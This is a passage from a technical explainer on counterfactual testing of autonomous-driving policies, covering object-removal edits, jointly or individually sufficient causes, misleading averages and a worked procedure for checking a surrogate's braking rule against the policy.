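The engineer's two edits produced the second and third rows. Only two kinds of policy would stop in both rows, one for which either cause is enough and one with the inertia problem, which stays stopped whatever happens. In the fourth row, where both causes are gone, only the policy with the inertia problem would stay stopped.

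The table also helps interpret the STEEX example, in which the classifier switched to "move forward" when the light turned green but the stopped car stayed in place. Either the classifier doesn't respond to the car, or it predicts stopping only when there is both a red light and a stopped car. Either would be dangerous in a real vehicle. Testing the classifier with a red light and no stopped car would show which is true.

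*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks the turn. The paper therefore uses an empty road as the reference instead of the full scene, which in the table means comparing the middle rows with the last row instead of the first. Either cause alone then makes the car stop, so the test finds both. But it misses causes that have an effect only together. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez show such a scene, in which two slow vehicles block both lanes and the car has to slow down. Their test removes one object at a time, so it finds these two vehicles but would miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. Some of the objects they count as attention's false alarms may therefore have mattered.

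Testing every combination of objects quickly becomes impractical, since ten objects give 1,024 scenes. Removing them one at a time and in pairs takes only 55 edits and would catch most cases of this sort. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark which road users influenced a human driver, then deleted the unmarked ones. The prediction error of motion-forecasting models changed by 25–38%, which suggests that the models respond to road users that people consider irrelevant. But *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that people judged the road users one by one while the test removed them in groups, and a group can have an effect that none of its members has alone.

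### From one decision to a whole drive

Most of these tests compare two plans made at a single moment, so they don't show how a difference between the plans affects the rest of the drive. Suppose removing a parked van makes the car plan to drive 0.5 m/s faster. The difference disappears if the car soon joins a queue, but if a light is about to turn red, it may determine whether the car gets through or waits half a minute. Small effects can also accumulate, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car that wasn't there into Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning.

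Driving both versions to the end in a simulator measures the full consequence and shows whether it matters on the road. But the two cars soon face different situations, so the final difference can't be attributed to any one decision. An engineer who wants to know what the policy responds to needs to compare the two versions at a single moment.

Averages across scenes can also mislead. In Yang and colleagues' study, the median change in distance from the pedestrian was between 0 and 3 centimetres for every policy in the scenes where the pedestrian was in the way. Yet the pedestrian's presence did change the plan in 121 cases, taking the car further from the pedestrian in 43 and closer in 42, with little change in distance in the rest. DiffusionDrive seldom reacted but typically moved away, while SimLingo moved closer 32 times and away 13 times. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so it may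 not have processed the real images correctly. Effects can also cancel within a single scene. In CEMA's first scenario, the other vehicle is faster than the car when it cuts in and slower afterwards, so its average speed over the whole scene could seem not to matter. CEMA splits each continuation in two for this reason.

Even a large, consistent effect does not show how the input produces it. If an engineer erases a pedestrian from a camera image, the vehicle in front still has its brake lights on. If the engineer instead removes the pedestrian from a simulation, that vehicle may never brake, so a change in the policy's driving may be a response to the vehicle alone. The effect can also take several routes inside the network. Erasing a cyclist may change both a driving VLA's text and its trajectory, even if the trajectory does not depend on the text. To find the route, researchers have to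 change something along it, for example by editing the text or replacing an internal feature through activation patching.

### Testing a surrogate's claim

Take a surrogate with the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within 2 metres of the lane". In the recordings, most such pedestrians were at marked crossings, so the policy may be braking for the markings instead. The rule can be tested as follows:

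1. Turn the rule into a prediction about a change. If the pedestrian disappears and the crossing remains, the braking should stop.
2. Make sure that rival explanations predict something else. A policy that brakes for markings would continue to brake. So would one that brakes for a braking vehicle ahead, so the test should use scenes without such a vehicle, or remove it in both versions.
3. Decide beforehand which scenes to use and how large a change counts. Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston before they tested them on 148 from Singapore. Only four held.
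4. Measure the policy's response to sham edits, such as filling in a patch of empty pavement.
5. Make the change, and give the same altered scenes to the policy and the surrogate. Recalculate the surrogate's features from the altered scene.
6. Compare the two scene by scene, then repeat the comparison in closed loop.

Suppose the policy and the surrogate both brake in all 200 chosen scenes. When the pedestrian is removed, the surrogate stops braking in all 200, but the policy stops in only 130. Sham edits, which leave the pedestrian in place, stop the policy's braking in 6. Removing the pedestrian has therefore reduced agreement from 100% to 65%. The pedestrian clearly matters to the policy in many scenes, but in the 70 where it still brakes, it is responding to something else, either as well as the pedestrian or instead.

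The next step is to put the pedestrian back in those 70 scenes and erase the markings. In scenes where the policy still brakes, the pedestrian may be enough to make it brake without the markings, and erasing both would confirm this. The surrogate then needs a second rule for crossings. In scenes where the policy drives on, the surrogate is wrong about the cause, and the car may not brake for someone crossing where there are no markings.
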